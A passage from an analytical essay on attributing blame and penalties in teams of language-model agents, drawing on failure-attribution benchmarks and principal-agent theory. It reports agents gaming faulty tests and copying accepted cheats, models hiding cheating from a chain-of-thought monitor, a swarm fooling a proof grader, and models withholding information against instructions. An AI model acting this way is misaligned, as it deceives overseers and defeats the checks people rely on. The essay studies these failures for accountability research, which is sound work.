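| Tracing dependencies (DeFA) | 72.3 | 52.7 | 85.4 | 80.3 |

Small teams inflate the scores for naming the right agent. *POIROT* (Dellibarda Varela, Sendra-Arranz and colleagues, 2026) used 121 of the runs by automatically assembled teams, 89 of which had three agents. Random guessing would name the right agent in about 36% of these runs. A judge can also name the right agent but point to the wrong step. On the longest Who&When logs, which have 33 to 130 steps, *DeFA* found the exact step only 17.2% of the time. Agents that work together for hours may produce much longer logs.

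The higher scores on the newer benchmark may partly reflect how its designers built it. *Auditing Failure Attribution* (2026) found cues in *Who&When Pro* that let a predictor match or beat the model GPT-4.1 without checking any step against another. The predictor may succeed because injected errors look out of place.

In the earlier warehouse example, a negligence rule stops giving operator X a reason to take care once the court misjudges each operator more than about 26% of the time. The best method in the table picks the wrong agent in 27.7% of the Who&When runs. The comparison is loose, because picking the one agent at fault in a team is a different task from judging each party's care. Still, it would be risky to use such a method to decide who pays.

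### When several agents are at fault

The concept of a decisive error does not suit joint violations. In the leak of customer records, one agent read the records and another emailed them out. Correcting either step would have prevented the leak, so both errors are decisive, and the tie-break puts all the blame on the agent that acted first. In the factory, correcting one planner's order leaves the other in place, so neither error is decisive. The same is true of the outage if we measure the agents against their allotments.

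Reid and colleagues call the last kind of case diffuse causation, in which many individually reasonable actions combine to cause harm and no step is decisive. Better records help when the log is incomplete or the decisive step is hard to recognise, but they don't help here, because the participating agents are responsible only as a group.

Benchmarks also differ on which agent is responsible when one fails to catch another's error. Suppose one agent invents a fact and a second agent, whose job is to check facts, misses it. Under the Who&When definition, the first agent is responsible because correcting the invention would have saved the run. *Seeing the Whole Elephant* (2026) looks for the point at which failure became inevitable, so under its definition the checker is responsible. This second definition is closer to identifying who should have prevented the failure than who caused it. A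 method could therefore score well on one benchmark by giving answers that count as wrong on the other.

Some work in 2026 no longer assumes a single culprit. *ASCon* (2026) defines the correct answer as a set of faulty agents, with each agent's faulty steps and error types. *VerifyMAS* (2026) lets the judge name several agents, but tells it to leave out any that only followed a faulty agent's instructions, unless their own actions also contributed. *Rethinking Failure Attribution in Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) scores a ranking of steps, so a method gets some credit for finding errors on which there is less agreement.

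*Causal Agent Replay* (2026) reruns a failed run with some steps resampled. When a failure needs two bad steps, changing one at a time has the same weakness as marginal contribution. Each step seems fully responsible if the other stays bad, and irrelevant if the other is resampled too. The Shapley value assigns half the responsibility to each step, which is more sensible for the leak, but it requires being able to rerun the agents many times.

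Tests with several culprits are much harder. Dellibarda Varela and colleagues built a benchmark that includes a simulated clinic, in which language-model agents and a walking robot plan therapy for children. The researchers injected up to five faults at once, such as the doctor misreporting a patient's pain or a parent pushing for too many sessions. An answer counts as correct only if it names exactly the right set of culprits.

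With DeepSeek V4.1 Flash, a single judge was right in 32% of the runs with one fault and 10% of those with several. When the agents discussed the failure and then voted, they were right in 68% and 29%, respectively. Some drop is expected, because if each of two faults has a 68% chance of being found, the chance of finding both is about 46%. The 29% result is well below that, even though the voting method is given the number of culprits.

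### When agents investigate one another

In the full version of this method, which Dellibarda Varela and colleagues call POIROT, each agent reviews its own conduct, reads the other agents' reviews, questions them and votes in private. The private reviews helped, but the discussion mostly made results worse. In the clinic, DeepSeek's accuracy over all runs was 63% when agents voted independently, straight after their own review, and 42% after the full procedure. Only a third of the runs had a single fault, so independent voting must have been right in at least 45% of the runs with several faults, compared with 29% for the full procedure.

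A simulated trading firm of twelve agents shows the reason most clearly. Its data feed contained a conspicuous but harmless anomaly, which most agents mentioned in their reviews. When the agents voted independently, they usually identified the real culprit, with 85% accuracy. After reading one another's reviews, many added the analyst who used the feed to their list of suspects, and accuracy fell to 36%. Questioning one another raised accuracy only to 67%.

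A single judge also rarely recognised faults that involved the doctor, the first agent to act, and tended to blame later agents or nobody. Across three models, it found the exact set of culprits in 3 of 180 such runs, while the full voting method did so in 45. When the parent was among the culprits, voters on two smaller models were right in 5 of 100 runs. A court that relied on such a method might overlook the only human who contributed to the harm.

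The agents in these experiments faced no penalty for being honest. POIROT gives the most weight to an agent that accuses only itself, on the assumption that an agent has the best information about its own conduct. If a confession cost the agent's operator money, the operator would have a reason to tell the agent not to confess.

### Penalties in training

A penalty can affect a language-model agent through training, through something the agent reads while it works, or through its operator. In training, the algorithm changes the agent's policy directly, as it did for the simulated cars and robots that learned to share a limit, so the agent doesn't have to fear or understand the penalty.

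The main difficulty with language models is that the penalty applies only to what the trainer can detect. *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid, 2026) reviews earlier work on reward hacking, which means earning a passing score by exploiting a flaw in the grading. In one 2025 study, researchers penalised models when a monitor found signs of cheating in their written reasoning. Under strong training pressure, the models kept cheating, but their reasoning no longer showed it. This is less of a problem for a constraint such as the limit of 10 requests, because the service counts the requests itself and doesn't rely on the agents' accounts.

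Training probably affects how agents behave in teams. In Vaid's experiments, described below, Claude Opus 5.5 never cheated, while the OpenAI models often did, and differences in training may partly explain this. But Vaid also cites a study in which an earlier Claude model copied teammates' cheats far more often than GPT-5.5 did, so which models cheat more may depend on the task.

### Penalties that agents read about

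Vaid ran 17 experiments with 20,111 agents, counting an agent once for each round it worked. Vaid fixed the design and predictions of each experiment in advance. The agents worked on programming problems in which one test expected a wrong value, so correct code always failed it. Their instructions were not to write code that targeted the tests, and to stop and explain if the task was impossible. An agent counted as cheating if it wrote such code to pass the faulty test.

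When agents worked alone, 7% cheated. Agents in teams could open a shared record of the code their teammates had submitted in the previous round, with each submission labelled as accepted or not. Of the agents that saw an accepted cheat, 94% cheated, compared with 4% of those that saw only honest work. The table shows the effect of changing one feature of what agents saw. All the figures are for gpt-5.6-luna, the model used for about 80% of the agents in the study.

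| Change | Cheating without it | Cheating with it |
|---|---|---|
| A sentence saying that code is accepted if it passes the visible tests | 6% | 44% |
| One accepted cheat in the record | 44% | 96% |
| A line saying that an audit reversed the acceptance and the cheater was penalised | 96% | 68% |
| One warning in the team chat, with the cheat unlabelled | 76% | 15% |

The third row comes closest to a test of deterrence. After reading that a teammate had been penalised for the same cheat, 68% of the agents still copied it, down from 96%. They read about the reversal in the same line, so we can't tell how much of the drop came from the penalty. They also weren't told what the penalty was or that they would face one too.

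Rejecting cheats didn't stop cheating from spreading either. An AI reviewer that read the code approved only 1 of 172 cheats, yet 34% of the agents that saw these cheats in the record went on to cheat. Vaid suggests two explanations. Agents may treat an "accepted" label as permission, and they often cited it in their reasoning. But the record also contains working code that passes a test no honest solution can pass, and that code stays visible even when the cheat is labeled "rejected". Announcing a punishment could therefore teach other agents the method while warning them against it.

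Warnings from honest teammates worked well if they came early. When the record contained an unlabelled cheat, 20% of agents cheated after a warning, but 82% cheated after the same warning if the system had already accepted the cheat.

Past experience had much less effect once a new agent took over. Within the same conversation, 70% of agents that had seen an accepted cheat went on to cheat on a second problem, compared with 32% of those whose first record had been empty. When a fresh agent took over with only the first agent's notes, the figures were 39% and 32%. If the effect of penalties weakens in the same way, punishing an agent in one conversation will have little effect on its successors unless the penalty is included in their records or training.

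Vaid also built 12 networks of 256 agents, each of which saw the code of six neighbours. One planted agent cheated in every round and 64 planted agents were always honest. None of the code was labelled as accepted. The share of the other agents that cheated rose from 11% in the first round after the planted cheat to 30% three rounds later. When the honest agents posted warnings, it rose to only 12%. Of the agents with a cheating neighbour, 44% cheated, compared with 2% of the rest. When the networks moved on to a second problem, none of the 3,055 agents cheated.

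### The first cheater, the imitators and the author of the rules

In the networks, the planted cheater looks like a but-for cause of most of the later cheating, because agents whose neighbours were all honest hardly ever cheated. In a separate experiment, though, 14% cheated after seeing six honest teammates fail. A method that looks for the earliest decisive error would probably identify only the planted cheater.

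The ordinary teams had no single first offender. A third of their agents cheated in the first round, before anyone had seen a teammate's work, so a team of 16 would have had about five first cheaters. One accepted cheat in the record raised cheating from 44% to 96%, and three raised it to 100%, so one cheat did nearly as much harm by example as three. If one of the three cheaters had been honest, the rate would have fallen by perhaps 4 percentage points. By marginal contribution, each is therefore responsible for almost nothing, while the Shapley value assigns each a third of the 56-point rise, or about 19 points.

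The imitators bear some of the blame, even though another agent cheated first. Each had the rule in its own instructions, could have stopped and reported the faulty test, and wrote its own code for the cheat. Nobody told them to cheat, so the exception in *VerifyMAS* for agents that only follow instructions would not cover them. Blaming them is also useful because it directs attention to the model they share. When Claude Opus 5.5 could see a cheat that had been accepted, it reported the faulty test in all 84 cases.

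The influence of imitation is harder to judge outside experiments. The Cooperative AI Foundation's *Lessons from Recent Multi-Agent Safety Incidents* describes agents that learned exploits from one another through a message board. They were unlikely to find the board unless they were already looking for ways to cheat, so the posts may have encouraged behaviour that had already begun. If so, the agents that posted first deserve less blame for what the others did.

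The strongest case is against the person or company that set the incentives. Before any agent had set an example, one sentence about how the system accepted work raised cheating from 6% to 44%. Whoever set the incentives also chose the model and was responsible for a test that agents could pass only by cheating. Yet a judge that can blame only the agents in a log can't identify whoever wrote that sentence. POIROT avoids this by starting with a list of everything that could have failed, including people, software and equipment.

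### Agents as employees

Rauba, Cepenas and van der Schaar (2026) argue in *Multi-Agent Systems Should be Treated as Principal-Agent Problems* that economics already has the right tools for teams of language-model agents. In a principal-agent problem, one party (the principal) delegates work to another (the agent), which knows things the principal doesn't and may want something different. The agent may hide what it does (moral hazard) or what kind of agent it is (adverse selection).

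In one example, a mine owner can't see whether a worker works hard. Hard work raises the chance of a $2,000 find from one third to two thirds. Without a find, the mine yields $500. On a fixed wage, the worker has no reason to work hard. With a $100 bonus for a find, working hard raises the worker's expected pay by about $33. If that is worth the effort to the worker, the owner's expected profit rises from $1,000 to about $1,433.

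Rauba and colleagues see the same structure when a supervising agent assigns tasks to others. Each agent sees inputs that the supervisor doesn't, and checking everything could take as much effort as doing the work. They also cite experiments in which models withheld information or worked against their instructions when they had a conflicting goal.

The theory assumes that agents maximise their own interests. Rauba and colleagues discuss the objection that even people don't do this, so there is little reason to expect it of language models. They reply that the assumption is more natural for models than for people, because developers train models to optimise an objective. But a model trained to score well on an objective doesn't necessarily pursue it once deployed. Vaid's agents changed their behaviour in response to a label, a warning and a sentence about how the system accepted work, none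 of which gave them any reward. They may have been following what the record seemed to permit, or copying code that worked, and they could have done either without calculating their expected reward.

Their own notation helps to show which of the tools might carry over. An agent's payoff is

vᵢ = uᵢ(x, θᵢ) + mᵢ,

where x is the outcome, θᵢ is the agent's private information and mᵢ is a payment or penalty. The designer of a system can change the payments or restrict which outcomes are possible. Payments work only if the agent values them, as the miner values money and a firm values profit. A fine means little to an agent that owns nothing. Restrictions, such as a token that caps B at 3 requests, work whatever the agent wants.

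The framework may therefore be more useful for finding where a team needs checks than for setting penalties. Rauba and colleagues acknowledge that it isn't clear what a contract with a language model would be, and they leave how to design suitable incentives to future research.

### Penalties for operators

Holding the operator liable can avoid this problem, because the operator does have money to lose. Vaid's results show that operators have effective ways to prevent cheating, such as choosing a different model, changing what the instructions say about acceptance, or making sure that warnings reach the team before the system accepts a submission. Vaid also recommends accepting code only after it passes hidden tests and letting honest agents reverse an acceptance.

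The last suggestion matters because honest agents can often only complain. The technology site tbreak describes a Google DeepMind study from September 2026 in which a swarm of agents worked on mathematical proofs. After 37 genuine solutions, one agent found a way to fool the automatic grader and shared it in the team's library. The swarm then got fake proofs of the remaining 34 problems accepted in 27 minutes. About 24% of the agents audited the fake proofs, warned the others, filed complaints or refused to take part, but they had no means of stopping the exploit, and only the people who ran the swarm could have given them one.

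None of this shows that liability would make operators use these measures. The laboratory tests of group penalties involved people who chose their own actions, whereas an operator acts through agents it may not fully control. An operator might also respond to liability by buying insurance, avoiding work with other companies' agents, or keeping fewer records of what its agents do.

Tracing doesn't have to be as accurate when operators are liable. If one company runs the whole team, it pays even if a judge picks the wrong agent, though it would still want the right answer so that it could fix the fault. But when the agents belong to different companies, as in the outage, blaming the wrong agent makes the wrong operator pay.
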